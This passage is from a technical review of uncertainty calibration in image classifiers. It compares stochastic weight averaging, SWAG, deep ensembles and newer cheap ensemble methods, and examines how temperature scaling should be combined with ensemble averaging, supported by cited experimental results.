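| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 11.75 | 9.46 | 4.67 | 3.13 |
| CIFAR-100 | VGG-16 | 20.57 | 8.12 | 12.17 | 3.64 |
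| CIFAR-100 | Wide ResNet | 6.38 | 6.20 | 5.60 | 3.37 |
| Tiny ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 12.62 | 8.88 | 3.35 | 3.57 |

With temperature scaling, averaging improved four of the five networks. But the averaged networks came from the epoch with the lowest validation loss, while the ordinary ones trained to the end, so part of the difference may be due to stopping early. The ECE also used 100 bins of about 100 images each. In a bin where the network is 80% accurate, chance alone produces an average gap of about 0.03 between confidence and measured accuracy, so several values in the last column may be mostly due to chance.

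### How SWAG samples networks

SWA keeps only the average of the weights. SWAG also records how they varied around it, and uses this to generate new networks whose predictions it averages. Maddox and colleagues describe the procedure:

1. During the SWA phase, keep a running average of the weights and another of their squares. The difference between the average square and the squared average is the variance of each weight.
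2. Store the last K deviations of the weights from their running average. These show which weights moved together. Maddox and colleagues used K = 20.
3. Draw a new set of weights from a Gaussian distribution centred on the SWA weights.
4. Recompute the batch-normalisation statistics for this network.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4, usually 30 times, and average the predicted probabilities.

The draw in step 3 is

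w = w_SWA + (1/√2) · s ⊙ z₁ + (1/√(2(K − 1))) · D z₂

where s holds the standard deviation of each weight, ⊙ means multiplication weight by weight, D has the K stored deviations as its columns, and z₁ and z₂ are lists of independent standard normal numbers. The first random term shakes each weight separately, and the second moves many weights together along directions that training actually took. Each term contains the full variance, so the formula gives each of them half.

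For K = 20, SWAG stores 22 numbers for each weight in the network. Training takes about as long as with SWA, but classifying an image takes 30 passes through the network. In a test with a wide ResNet on CIFAR-100, about three samples were enough to match the NLL of SWA, and about 30 were needed for stable accuracy. The batch-normalisation passes add computation, so on ImageNet Maddox and colleagues ran them on a random 10% of the training images for each sample.

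On clean images, SWAG had a lower ECE than SWA with a fitted temperature for only three of the eight networks. Its NLL was lower for seven, though sometimes by very little (0.821 against 0.823 for the ResNet-152). If the main concern is the confidence of the top class on clean images, SWA with a fitted temperature would give most of the benefit in a single pass.

The spread of the samples depends on the learning rate, because larger steps scatter the weights more widely. Maddox and colleagues list as an advantage of SWAG over temperature scaling that it needs no validation set, but they also suggest choosing the learning rate by its validation NLL, so in practice SWAG needs validation images too.

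### From CIFAR-10 to STL-10

Maddox and colleagues also tested the CIFAR-10 networks on STL-10, a set of photographs from a different source with nearly the same classes. They did not retrain the networks or refit the temperature. The table gives the ECE.

| Network | Ordinary | SWA | SWA with temperature | SWAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.215 | 0.208 | 0.209 | 0.146 |
| ResNet-164 | 0.176 | 0.174 | 0.165 | 0.111 |
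| Wide ResNet | 0.156 | 0.141 | 0.137 | 0.102 |

SWA helped only slightly, and a temperature fitted on CIFAR-10 images added little. SWAG's ECE was more than a quarter lower than SWA's for every network. Accuracy did not improve (for the wide ResNet, it was 77.5% with SWA and 77.1% with SWAG), so the gain must come from lower confidence. This fits the inference from the expansion. The SWAG networks surround the SWA average, but SWAG averages their predictions, so their disagreement can lower confidence.

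However, STL-10 has a monkey class in place of CIFAR-10's frog class. Maddox and colleagues scored the networks on all ten STL-10 classes, so the monkeys count as errors and inflate every ECE in the table.

By a rough calculation, the monkeys could account for about half of the wide ResNet's reported ECE with SWA. The network was 77.5% accurate with an ECE of 0.141, which implies a mean confidence of about 91.6% if it was overconfident in every bin. Suppose a tenth of the images are monkeys, and the network misclassifies them all with a mean confidence of 80%. On the other nine classes, it would then be 86% accurate and 93% confident, an ECE of about 0.07. SWAG may also owe part of its lead to lower confidence on the monkeys, which would help with unknown classes but not under ordinary shift.

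In a separate experiment on unknown classes alone, Maddox and colleagues trained a wide ResNet on five CIFAR-10 classes and tested it on all ten. They compared the entropy of its predictions on known and unknown classes, using a symmetrised Kullback–Leibler divergence that is larger when the two are easier to tell apart. The divergence was 3.31 for SWAG, 3.14 for ordinary training and 1.68 for SWA. The lack of disagreement between networks can't explain why SWA did worse than ordinary training, since both use a single network. The result is a reason not to rely on SWA alone to flag unfamiliar images.

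The deviations that SWAG stores cover very few of the directions in which the weights could vary, so Maddox and colleagues expect it to underestimate the uncertainty in most of the others. Its samples also stay near one solution, which Gillis and Trappenberg think limits its ability to detect unfamiliar inputs.

### SWAG against a small ensemble

Maddox and colleagues compared SWAG with deep ensembles in one case, a ResNet-164 on CIFAR-100.

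| Method | Training runs | Passes per image | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of three networks | 3 | 3 | 0.692 |
| Ensemble of five networks | 5 | 5 | 0.648 |
| One SWAG model | 1 | 30 | 0.660 |

One SWAG model came between the two ensembles with a third or a fifth of the training, but it needed six to ten times as many passes per image. The ensemble of three was also more accurate, at 82.1% compared with 79.9% for SWAG. A higher NLL despite better accuracy suggests poor calibration, which a fitted temperature might have repaired. Maddox and colleagues did not report the ensembles with one, so the comparison doesn't meet the rule of judging each method at its own best temperature. (Three SWAG models from separate runs together reached 0.618.)

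In the reviews released by NeurIPS 2019, one reviewer questioned the baselines, asking why anyone should fit a Gaussian when they could simply average the predictions of the networks saved during training. The published paper includes this comparison. On CIFAR-100, averaging the predictions gave a lower NLL than SWAG for the VGG-16 (0.898 against 0.948) but a higher one for the two larger designs (for example, 0.766 against 0.608 for the wide ResNet). The reviewer welcomed the results but was still unsure when or why the Gaussian would help.

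Another reviewer objected to the lack of a comparison with ordinary ensembles. An ensemble with as many networks as SWAG has samples takes the same computation at prediction time, and the reviewer expected it to perform substantially better. The comparison with three and five networks doesn't test this, because SWAG used 30 samples. After the response to the reviews, the reviewer still doubted that SWAG would beat an ensemble when computation at prediction time is limited.

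## Training an ensemble and averaging its predictions

SWA and SWAG both start from the weights of a single training run. A deep ensemble uses several separate runs and combines only their predictions. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell set out the procedure in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*:

1. Choose one network design and a loss that is a proper scoring rule, such as the NLL.
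2. Create M networks of this design, each with its own random starting weights.
3. Train each network on the whole training set, with the images in its own random order. The networks don't interact, so they can train at the same time on different machines.
4. Run every new image through all M networks and average their probabilities.

In symbols, the ensemble's probability for class k is

p(k | x) = (1/M) Σ_m p_m(k | x)

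where p_m(k | x) is the probability from member m. The ensemble predicts the class with the highest average, and that average is its confidence.

Bagging is an older way of making members differ. It trains each member on N images drawn at random, with replacement, from the N training images. The draws miss a given image with probability (1 − 1/N)^N, or about 0.37, so each member learns from about 63% of the images. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that bagging made their ensembles worse, and that random starting weights and random image orders were enough to make the members differ.

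### How many members

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues recommend five members by default. In their ImageNet results, the benefit of adding members levels off. The Brier scores use the formula given at the start, without division by the number of classes.

| Members | Error rate | NLL | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.2% | 0.959 | 0.317 |
| 2 | 20.5% | 0.867 | 0.294 |
| 3 | 19.7% | 0.836 | 0.286 |
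| 5 | 19.1% | 0.809 | 0.280 |
| 10 | 18.7% | 0.789 | 0.275 |

For the Brier score, a short calculation predicts this pattern. Averaging M independent quantities divides their variance by M, so the expected score is

B_M = B_∞ + V/M

where V is the variance of the members' probabilities, summed over classes and averaged over images, and B_∞ is the score of an unlimited ensemble. Two members therefore give half of the possible improvement, five give 80% and ten give 90%. The first two rows of the table imply V = 0.046 and B_∞ = 0.271, which predicts 0.280 for five members and 0.276 for ten.

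Gillis and Trappenberg describe ensembles of five networks as common practice, and Ovadia and colleagues judged about five sufficient on corrupted images. An ensemble of five needs five times as much computation for training and prediction as one network, and five times the storage. With enough hardware, the networks can process an image in parallel, which avoids most of the delay but doesn't reduce the computation. For cases where memory is limited, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues suggest distillation, which means training one simpler network to reproduce the ensemble's predictions.

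### Averaging never raises confidence above the members' average

Let k* be the class that the ensemble predicts. No member can give k* a higher probability than it gives its own top class, so

(1/M) Σ_m p_m(k*) ≤ (1/M) Σ_m max_k p_m(k).

The left side is the ensemble's confidence and the right side is the average confidence of its members. The two are equal only if k* is the top class, or tied for it, in every member. Here is an invented example with three members:

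| | Class A | Class B | Class C | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| Member 2 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| Member 3 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Ensemble | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.07 | 0.53 |

The members' average confidence is 0.78, but the ensemble's is 0.53, because member 2 predicts a different class. If member 2 had assigned its 0.85 to class A, the ensemble's confidence would also have been 0.78.

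Since the inequality holds for every image, it also holds for the mean confidence over a test set. Accuracy usually rises too, so the signed calibration error increases. This helps if the members are overconfident. If they are well calibrated, the ensemble tends to be underconfident, though a fitted temperature can correct this on clean images. The ensemble's NLL and Brier score are never worse than the members' average, because both scores are convex functions of the probabilities, but its ECE can be worse.

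Some authors average the logits instead, as *Asymmetric Duos* (2025) does in its definition of a deep ensemble. After the softmax, the ensemble's probabilities are proportional to the geometric mean of the members' probabilities. In the example, this changes little, giving 0.56, 0.35 and 0.09. But the ensemble's confidence can now exceed the members' average confidence. For the strange image in the section on weight averaging, averaging the logits gives a confidence of 0.881, while the networks' average is 0.788.

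Averaging logits also lets one extreme member outweigh the others. Suppose there are two classes, and two members give the first class a probability of 0.9 while a third gives it 0.0001. The averaged probability is 0.60, but averaging the logits gives 0.17 and reverses the prediction. Averaging probabilities is more common and guards better against overconfidence.

### When members disagree, and when they don't

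Training pushes every member towards the same labels on the same images, so the members mostly agree on new images that resemble the training images. On unfamiliar images, the predictions depend more on each member's random start and image order, so they tend to differ. Averaging these differing predictions lowers the ensemble's confidence without a fitted temperature. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues saw this when they trained networks on handwritten digits and tested them on letters. The members agreed most on the letter I, which looks like a 1, and less on letters that don't look like any digit.

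The members of an ensemble are not guaranteed to disagree, though. If they all rely on the same detail and fog hides it, they may all make the same mistake, and the ensemble will be as confident as its average member. *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) warns that overconfidence can pass from the members to the whole ensemble in this way.

Even ensemble members with different designs can share most of their errors. *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models for Explainable Brain Tumor MRI* (2026) compared six networks of different designs on about 1,600 brain scans. Any two networks gave the same answer on at least 95.4% of the scans, and all six misclassified the same 52. Simple averaging misclassified about 73 scans, so most of its errors were probably shared by all six networks. No combination was significantly more accurate than the best single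 network, although simple averaging had the lowest ECE of all the methods, at 0.019.

### Why separate runs differ more than points along one run

Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, measured how much two networks differ by the share of test images to which they assign different classes. Less accurate networks have more room to differ, so they divided this share by the error rate:

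diversity = (1/n) Σ_i [ŷ₁(x_i) ≠ ŷ₂(x_i)] / (1 − a)

where ŷ₁ and ŷ₂ are the two networks' predicted classes and a is the accuracy of the second network. Identical predictions give zero. Two ten-class networks that are both 90% accurate and make unrelated errors would disagree on 18.9% of images, a diversity of 1.89.

"Deep Ensembles: A Loss Landscape Perspective" compared independently trained networks with networks saved along one training run, and with networks sampled around one solution by dropout, by random steps or from Gaussian distributions like the one in SWAG. At similar accuracy, the independent networks' predictions differed more from one another than those of networks sampled by any of these methods, though less than they would if the networks' errors were unrelated. The first tests used small networks on CIFAR-10, but the advantage of independent training was even clearer with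 larger networks on harder datasets.

Fort and colleagues also showed photographs of house numbers to networks trained on CIFAR-10. They took five networks from each source and summed the Kullback–Leibler divergences of each network's prediction from the average prediction.

| Source of the five networks | Divergence |
|---|---|
| Independent runs | 0.384 |
| Random steps from one solution | 0.155 |
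| Points along one run | 0.153 |
| Gaussian along five main directions of one run | 0.087 |
| Gaussian that varies each weight separately | 0.034 |

Independently trained networks also disagreed most on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, and their lead was larger there than on clean images. Averaging networks that make nearly the same predictions does little to reduce overconfidence, which helps explain why ensembles tend to do better under shift than methods that stay near one solution.

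Independent training runs end in separate low-loss regions, and the straight line between two of them crosses weights with a high loss. SWA therefore cannot average the weights of independently trained networks, although their predictions average well. Researchers have found curved paths that connect such regions at a low loss. Fort and colleagues followed one and found that accuracy stayed almost constant while the predictions changed, so two networks can be equally accurate and still make different mistakes.

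Fort and colleagues also varied the random start and the image order separately. Both increased diversity, but the random start mattered more.

### The Bayesian reading

In Bayesian inference, a prediction is an average over all weights that the training data leave plausible:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

where D is the training data and p(w | D), the posterior, gives the plausibility of the weights w. Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, argue that a deep ensemble approximates this integral. Weights close together give almost the same predictions, so a few distant solutions add more to the average than many samples near one. They tested this on a small regression problem, where 200 runs of a slow but accurate sampling method gave a nearly exact answer. An ensemble of 50 networks came closer to that answer than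 a standard approximation around one solution.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues called their method non-Bayesian. Bayesian averaging assumes that one hypothesis is true and averages only until there is enough data to identify it, whereas an ensemble can combine hypotheses that are all false. Wilson and Izmailov replied that the members of a deep ensemble have the same architecture and training set, so they too would converge on a single hypothesis as data accumulate.

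Seligmann and colleagues found less support for the Bayesian reading on CIFAR-10. They compared several methods with samples from the posterior, and modern methods built around a single solution approximated it better than deep ensembles did. An ensemble can still be well calibrated without approximating the posterior well, so the dispute matters mainly to people who want to interpret the spread of the members as a posterior distribution.

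### Could one larger network do the same?

In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues tested whether ensembles offer anything a single larger network cannot. They collected 137 CIFAR-10 networks and 78 ImageNet networks, and trained ten more designs on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet, five times each. Their ensembles usually had four members. The shifted data included corrupted images, new test sets collected the same way as the originals, and CINIC-10, which has CIFAR-10's classes but photographs from ImageNet.

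Their first test was whether disagreement tells users something that a single network's uncertainty does not. They split the ensemble's uncertainty into two parts:

1 − Σ_k p(k)² = diversity + average over members of (1 − Σ_k p_m(k)²)

where p(k) is the ensemble's probability for class k, and diversity is the variance of the members' probabilities, summed over classes. In the earlier example with three members, this is 0.55 = 0.22 + 0.33. Diversity was higher on shifted images than on clean ones. But among images with the same average member uncertainty, it was nearly identical on both. The members disagreed more under shift because each of them was already less certain. (In a separate calculation, exact Bayesian inference did give extra variance on shifted data, which is another reason to doubt that members are true posterior samples.)

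In the second test, Abe and colleagues compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18s with one wider ResNet. The two had almost the same Brier score, about 0.084 on clean CIFAR-10 images and 0.210 on a newly collected test set. They also improved on a single ResNet-18 for much the same images. The correlation between their improvements was 0.81 on clean images and 0.76 on the new set, about as high as the correlation between the improvements of two ensembles with matched performance.

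The third test used the whole collection. Among single networks, performance on clean data largely predicts performance on shifted data. The ensembles followed the same trends for error rate, NLL, Brier score and a squared version of the calibration error, so they did no better under shift than their results on clean images would predict. The same was true of ensembles that mixed different designs. Abe and colleagues could not run the test for ordinary ECE, because a network's ECE on clean data hardly predicts its ECE under shift.

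Ensembles can still be useful, although these results make it hard to claim that they have a special kind of robustness. Abe and colleagues agree that an ensemble improves on its own members, and they acknowledge that training one network to match it is not always straightforward. Their wide ResNet was a good match, but a developer would have to find such a network. Choosing a larger one is risky because Roschewitz and colleagues found that calibration under shift tended to get worse as networks grew. Averaging the predictions of more members, by contrast, cannot raise confidence above the members' average confidence.

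### Members from one pretrained network

Many developers now build a classifier by fine-tuning a network that someone else has trained on a large image collection. All members of an ensemble then start from the same weights, except in the new final layer, and otherwise differ only in the image order and any other randomness in training. The ensemble therefore largely lacks the most important source of diversity, which is different starting weights.

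Sadrtdinov, Pozdeev and colleagues (2023) measured the loss in accuracy in *To Stay or Not to Stay in the Pre-train Basin*. They compared ensembles of five ResNet-50s that started from one pretrained network with ensembles that started from five networks pretrained independently on ImageNet.

| Images | One pretrained network | Five pretrained networks |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 97.52% | 97.69% |
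| CIFAR-100 | 85.65% | 86.82% |
| SUN-397 (scenes) | 62.23% | 64.65% |

The gaps were equal or smaller, at 0.17 to 1.27 points, when pretraining used no labels. Accuracy did not drop noticeably along the straight line between the weights of two members fine-tuned from the same network, so they had stayed in one low-loss region. A higher learning rate or longer training can push members out of that region, but they then lose the benefit of pretraining. The best remedy Sadrtdinov and colleagues found was to fine-tune one network first and start all the others from it with a fresh learning-rate cycle. With supervised pretraining, this raised accuracy to 86.30% on CIFAR-100 and 64.20% on the scenes. These accuracy results do not directly measure the effect on calibration.

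*LoRA-Ensemble* (2024) found the same lack of diversity in 16 networks fully fine-tuned to classify skin lesions. The networks stayed close to their pretrained weights. Networks that kept those weights fixed and learned only a small added matrix for each layer were much more diverse.

Ensemble members that share all their features can differ even less. *Beyond Accuracy* built its ensembles from small classifiers trained on the outputs of one pretrained satellite-image network, so any cloud damage to those outputs affects every member's input. Under simulated cloud of medium severity, the ensembles reduced miscalibration but left much of it.

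### Cheaper substitutes

Several methods from 2026 try to get the benefit of an ensemble without training and storing M full networks. Turkoglu, Mühlematter and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles*, write each weight matrix of a pretrained network as

W = U Σ Vᵀ

where U and V contain directions and the diagonal matrix Σ contains the singular values, which set the strength of each direction. All members share U and V. Each has its own singular values, biases and final layer, and starts with its singular values changed at random by about 1%. The members then train together. Apart from the final layers, eight members add only about 1% to the number of weights in a typical transformer.

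The table gives accuracy followed by ECE, both in percent, for ensembles of four. The full ensembles consist of separately fine-tuned networks.

| Images | One network | Full ensemble | One network, singular values only | Singular value ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 86.3, 3.9 | 91.5, 0.9 | 91.8, 1.8 | 95.4, 1.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 82.1, 6.2 | 85.4, 3.9 | 82.6, 1.1 | 85.6, 2.1 |
| Textures | 60.2, 11.6 | 65.4, 7.6 | 78.4, 8.2 | 79.5, 6.3 |
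| Pets | 81.4, 8.6 | 89.2, 13.3 | 87.2, 1.9 | 90.1, 2.2 |

The singular value ensemble was more accurate than the full ensemble on all four datasets and had a lower ECE on three. However, much of this advantage comes from training only the singular values, not from having several members. A single network trained this way beat the full ensemble by 13 points on the textures dataset, and had a lower ECE than the singular value ensemble on CIFAR-100 and the pets dataset. A fairer comparison would be with several networks whose singular values were trained in separate runs.

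The full ensemble's high ECE on the pets probably reflects underconfidence. Training lasted only about 200 steps, and averaging the predictions then raised accuracy by 8 points but could not raise the mean confidence.

Turkoglu and colleagues found that the singular value ensemble was better calibrated than the full ensemble on heavily corrupted CIFAR-100 images. The singular value method depends on good pretraining, and with random starting weights it performed worst of all the methods they compared. It also doesn't reduce computation at prediction time, since every member still needs its own pass.

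*Controllable Diversity in Normalization-Based Implicit Ensembles via Softmax-Temperature Modulation* (2026) turns a pretrained network into an ensemble by modifying its normalisation layers and fine-tuning briefly. The resulting ensemble matched full ensembles on CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-50 but ranked in the middle of the methods compared on CIFAR-10. Sharing most of the weights can also remove the benefit of ensembling. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) found that BatchEnsemble, an older substitute for full ensembles, behaved more like one network than like several.

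Perturb-and-Correct needs no further training of the whole network. Quint (2026), in *Perturb and Correct*, makes each member from a finished network in two steps:

1. Add random changes to the weights of a hidden layer.
2. Refit the next layer by least squares, so that its outputs on a sample of training images stay close to the original ones.

The members then agree on familiar images but may disagree on others, where the correction no longer cancels the random changes. On CIFAR-10, the method was 95.6% accurate, compared with 96.6% for an ensemble of five independently trained networks. The method was slightly better than the ensemble at detecting unknown classes. The chance that an unknown-class image received a higher uncertainty score than a CIFAR-10 image was 91.6% for similar datasets and 95.1% for dissimilar ones, compared with 91.1% and 94.6% for the ensemble.

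Training the original network took 8,010 seconds, and building the members added at most about 100 seconds. Quint estimates that training 50 separate networks would take about 400,500 seconds. Prediction took about as long as with a full ensemble of the same size.

On clean ImageNet images, a Perturb-and-Correct ensemble of 20 members lowered the ECE of a vision transformer from 0.091 to 0.054, while accuracy fell from 81.1% to 80.8%. Quint's procedure also fits a temperature, which may explain part of the improvement. The ImageNet comparison doesn't include a full ensemble, and the image experiments tested unknown classes but not calibration on shifted images of known classes. Quint also cautions that the members may not disagree more when the data shift. If the correction still works on the shifted images, the members will agree with the original network even where it is wrong.

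## Combining temperature, weight averaging and ensembles

Temperature scaling, weight averaging and ensembling act at different points, so a developer can use all three on one classifier. The order matters because fitting a temperature to each ensemble member before averaging gives different confidences from fitting a single temperature to the averaged probabilities.

### Why calibrated members make an underconfident ensemble

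Let a and c be the members' average accuracy and average confidence, and A and C the accuracy and mean confidence of the ensemble. Then

A − C = (a − c) + (A − a) + (c − C).

The left side is the ensemble's signed calibration error. The right side is the sum of the members' signed error, the accuracy gained by averaging and the confidence lost by averaging. The lost confidence is never negative, as the previous section showed, and the accuracy gain is usually positive. If the members are calibrated, their error is zero and the ensemble is underconfident by the sum of the other two terms.

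Wu and Gales (2021) show in *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?* that if mean confidence equals accuracy for every member and for the ensemble, the ensemble cannot be more accurate than its average member. They also show that comparing the average probability for each class with how often that class occurs can fail to detect an underconfident ensemble. If the two match for every member, they also match for the ensemble, even when its top-class confidence is too low.

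If fully calibrated networks disagree anywhere, averaging their predictions cannot produce a fully calibrated ensemble. A fully calibrated network's expected Brier score equals the score implied by its probabilities, which is the average of 1 − Σ_k p(k)². Averaging the members' predictions lowers the actual score by V, the variance of their probabilities summed over classes, but raises the implied score by V. In the ImageNet results of Lakshminarayanan and colleagues, averaging five members lowered the Brier score from 0.317 to 0.280, so V was 0.037. Had those members been fully calibrated, the ensemble's implied score would have been 0.354.

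### Three procedures on one example

Suppose three networks sort images into two classes. Out of 1,000 clean images, they agree on 820 and are right on 800 of those. On the other 180, two outvote one, and the majority is right 120 times. Each network is outvoted equally often, so each is 90% accurate, and the ensemble is 92% accurate. Each network's confidence is 0.93 on every image.

Under shift, the networks agree on only 600 of 1,000 images and are right on 500 of those. The majority is right on 260 of the remaining 400, so the ensemble is 76% accurate. Each network alone is now 72% accurate, with a confidence of 0.88. All temperatures in the table were fitted on clean images.

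| Procedure | Clean confidence | Clean signed error | Shifted confidence | Shifted signed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No temperature | 87.8% | +0.04 | 77.9% | −0.02 |
| T = 1.18 for each member, then average | 85.2% | +0.07 | 75.3% | +0.01 |
| Average, then T = 0.71 | 92.4% | 0.00 | 83.5% | −0.08 |

Each network was slightly overconfident on clean images, so its fitted temperature was above 1. The ensemble was already underconfident, and lowering its members' confidence made it more so. The temperature fitted after averaging was below 1, which corrected the underconfidence.

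### Evidence on clean images

Wu and Gales trained networks of four designs on 45,000 CIFAR-100 images, kept 5,000 for validation, and combined ten networks of each design into an ensemble. The table compares single networks and ensembles without temperature scaling.

| Network | Accuracy, single | Accuracy, ensemble | ECE, single | ECE, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 42.1% | 49.2% | 2.9% | 11.6% |
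| DenseNet-100 | 76.0% | 81.3% | 11.7% | 2.5% |
| DenseNet-121 | 78.9% | 82.7% | 9.4% | 1.6% |
| Wide ResNet | 80.1% | 83.5% | 4.8% | 3.2% |

Averaging improved calibration for the three overconfident designs. But the LeNets were already close to calibrated, and averaging them quadrupled the ECE. The seven-point gain in accuracy accounts for more than half of the LeNet ensemble's ECE.

Wu and Gales then fitted temperatures by minimising ECE on the validation images. With a separate temperature for each member, the ECEs were 3.2%, 2.1%, 1.6% and 1.9%, in the order of the table. With a single temperature applied after averaging, they were 2.2%, 1.8%, 1.6% and 1.8%. A fair comparison of scaling before and after averaging would have shown larger differences. If each LeNet's confidence had matched its accuracy, the ensemble would have been underconfident by at least seven percentage points, so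 its ECE of 3.2% shows that the separate temperatures did not calibrate the members. Those temperatures were probably chosen to suit the ensemble. The paper's reliability curves, which start from calibrated members, show underconfident ensembles.

The same problem arises when an ensemble mixes network designs. Wu and Gales calibrated each of the four ten-network ensembles and averaged them with equal weights, which gave an ECE of 12.2%. Applying a final temperature reduced it to 2.2%. When they chose the weights by likelihood instead, the LeNets received a weight of only 0.02, and the combined ensemble's ECE was 2.2% before the final temperature and 1.2% after it.

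Rahaman and Thiery (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, compared the orders more directly. These are their results for ResNets trained on the full CIFAR-100 training set:

| Procedure | Accuracy | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 70.8% | 9.8% | 1.17 |
| One network with its own temperature | 70.8% | 2.1% | 1.07 |
| Ensemble, no temperature | 78.4% | 5.9% | 0.782 |
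| Ensemble, temperature for each member | 78.4% | 13.2% | 0.859 |
| Ensemble, one temperature after averaging | 78.4% | 3.4% | 0.770 |

Calibrating the members first more than doubled the ensemble's ECE. Of the 13.2 points, 7.6 correspond to the gain in accuracy and about 5.6 to the confidence lost because the members disagree. The ensemble was probably underconfident even without temperature scaling. If its members were overconfident in every bin, their mean confidence was about 80.6%. Averaging their predictions cannot raise that, so the ensemble could have been overconfident by at most about two points overall. In all of Rahaman and Thiery's experiments, the best temperature after averaging was below 1.

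They focused on small training sets, training 30 networks with strong Mixup, which blends pairs of images and labels, on as few as 1,000 images, 50 of which they kept for fitting the temperature. Mixup tends to make single networks underconfident, and averaging the networks' predictions made this worse. Fitting one temperature after averaging could halve the ECE of the plain ensemble while keeping its gains in NLL and Brier score. *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation Can Harm Your Calibration* also reports that ensembling and augmentation each improve calibration alone, but using both can make it worse.

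Rahaman and Thiery also tried dividing every member's logits by one shared temperature before averaging, choosing the temperature that minimised the ensemble's NLL. The members were slightly overconfident, but the ensemble was nearly calibrated, and the method did about as well as fitting a temperature after averaging. So scaling before averaging can work without harm if the temperature is fitted using the ensemble's loss. Scaling after averaging is still simpler and, unlike scaling the members, never changes the ensemble's predicted class.

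The benefit of temperature scaling varies between datasets. Mohammadzadeh, Prachaseree and Lejeune (2022), in *Investigating Deep Learning Model Calibration for Classification Problems in Mechanics*, tested ten-network ensembles on seven sets of simulated mechanical data. Averaging alone lowered both the error and the ECE on all seven. Temperature scaling before or after averaging gave inconsistent results. On one dataset, where the networks had to find cracks covering only 2.9% of the pixels, scaling the members before averaging did much worse than averaging alone.

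### The same choice under shift

The equation for A − C also predicts how each order behaves when the images change. Fitting the members' temperatures on clean images brings a − c close to zero on those images. Under shift, the members usually become overconfident and a − c turns negative. The accuracy gain and lost confidence from averaging still raise A − C, and the lost confidence often grows because the members disagree more. In the example, each scaled member is overconfident by 0.125 on shifted images. Averaging adds 0.04 in accuracy and removes 0.092 in confidence, which leaves the ensemble underconfident by 0.007.

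Fitting a temperature after averaging removes this underconfidence by bringing the ensemble's average confidence close to its accuracy on clean images. A temperature below 1 also raises confidence on every shifted image. Calibrating after averaging can therefore work better than calibrating the members first on clean images, but worse under shift. Roschewitz and colleagues found in 2025 that calibrating the members first was more effective on natural shifts.

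However, nothing adjusts the size of the reserve to the size of the shift. If the example's ensemble gave the same outputs but were right on only 60% of the shifted images, the signed errors would be −0.18 without a temperature, −0.15 with member temperatures and −0.24 with a temperature fitted afterwards. Members that make the same mistakes with high confidence provide little reserve. The clean predictions also stay underconfident whether or not a shift occurs.

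If an ensemble is underconfident enough, correcting this with a temperature can improve calibration even on damaged images. Rahaman and Thiery tested their Mixup-trained CIFAR-10 networks on images with Gaussian noise. The ECE was 6.6% for single networks, 15.1% for the plain ensemble and 1.7% for the ensemble with a temperature fitted after averaging. By the same reasoning as before, the plain ensemble must have been mostly underconfident, despite the noise. Rahaman and Thiery did not test member temperatures on these images.

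### Tuning the members together

Temperature is only one of the settings that can suit a single network better than an ensemble. *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025) compares separate and joint tuning of three settings: weight decay, temperature and the epoch at which training stops. The reason to expect a difference is that

ensemble loss = average member loss − benefit from disagreement.

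Tuning each ensemble member separately lowers the average loss but does not account for the benefit of disagreement among members. A setting that makes every member slightly worse can still improve the ensemble if it makes their predictions differ more.

The table gives the ECE on clean test data with 5% of the training data held out. The joint version uses one shared temperature inside the average.

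| Task | Members | No temperature | Separate temperatures | Joint temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4 | 0.009 | 0.013 | 0.005 |
| Graphs | 4 | 0.028 | 0.048 | 0.039 |
| Forest types from map data | 8 | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| News topics | 8 | 0.021 | 0.042 | 0.021 |

Separate temperatures made calibration worse on three of the four tasks. The joint temperature was never worse than separate ones, but on graphs it was worse than using no temperature. Fitting a temperature after averaging gave almost the same result as the joint temperature, though this comparison used a single random start.

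The best weight decay for an ensemble of four CIFAR-10 networks was about a quarter lower than for a single network. Using the lower value reduced the ensemble's ECE from 0.009 to 0.006, with no significant change in the error rate. Finding it requires training a full ensemble for every candidate value, which is a lot of computation for that gain.

Stopping the members together adds little overhead if they train in parallel. After each epoch, the program computes the ensemble's validation NLL, and all members stop once it has not improved for ten epochs. Joint stopping let the members train longer than separate stopping did and lowered error and NLL on all four tasks. The individual members generally became less well calibrated, but the ensemble's calibration improved or stayed the same. Adding a temperature to these ensembles brought no significant further benefit.

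Joint tuning requires validation images that no member has trained on. If each member holds out a different set, as in cross-validation, the other members have trained on those images, so the ensemble's validation loss is misleadingly low. The simplest solution is to hold out the same images from every member. Holding out 1 to 5% of the data usually worked best, which is 500 to 2,500 images for CIFAR-10. Holding out 20% raised the ensemble's error rate from about 4.1% to 4.7%.

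Much smaller validation sets were unreliable. With 50 CIFAR-10 images, the ensemble's average test NLL was 0.54 after joint scaling and 0.13 without it. At a 4% error rate, some sets of 50 images contain no mistakes, and the temperature fitted on those sets falls towards zero.

The study also proposes a compromise for small datasets, which arranges the held-out parts of the data in a ring and has each member leave out two neighbouring parts. Each part is then new to two members, and all the data are used to train at least one member. However, only pairs of members can be evaluated together. A temperature chosen for pairs may not suit four members, which could explain why the CIFAR-10 ECE was 0.007 with this design and 0.005 with a shared validation set. Separate or overlapping validation sets are also risky for methods such as BatchEnsemble, whose members share most of their weights, because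 one member's training can leak information about another's validation images.

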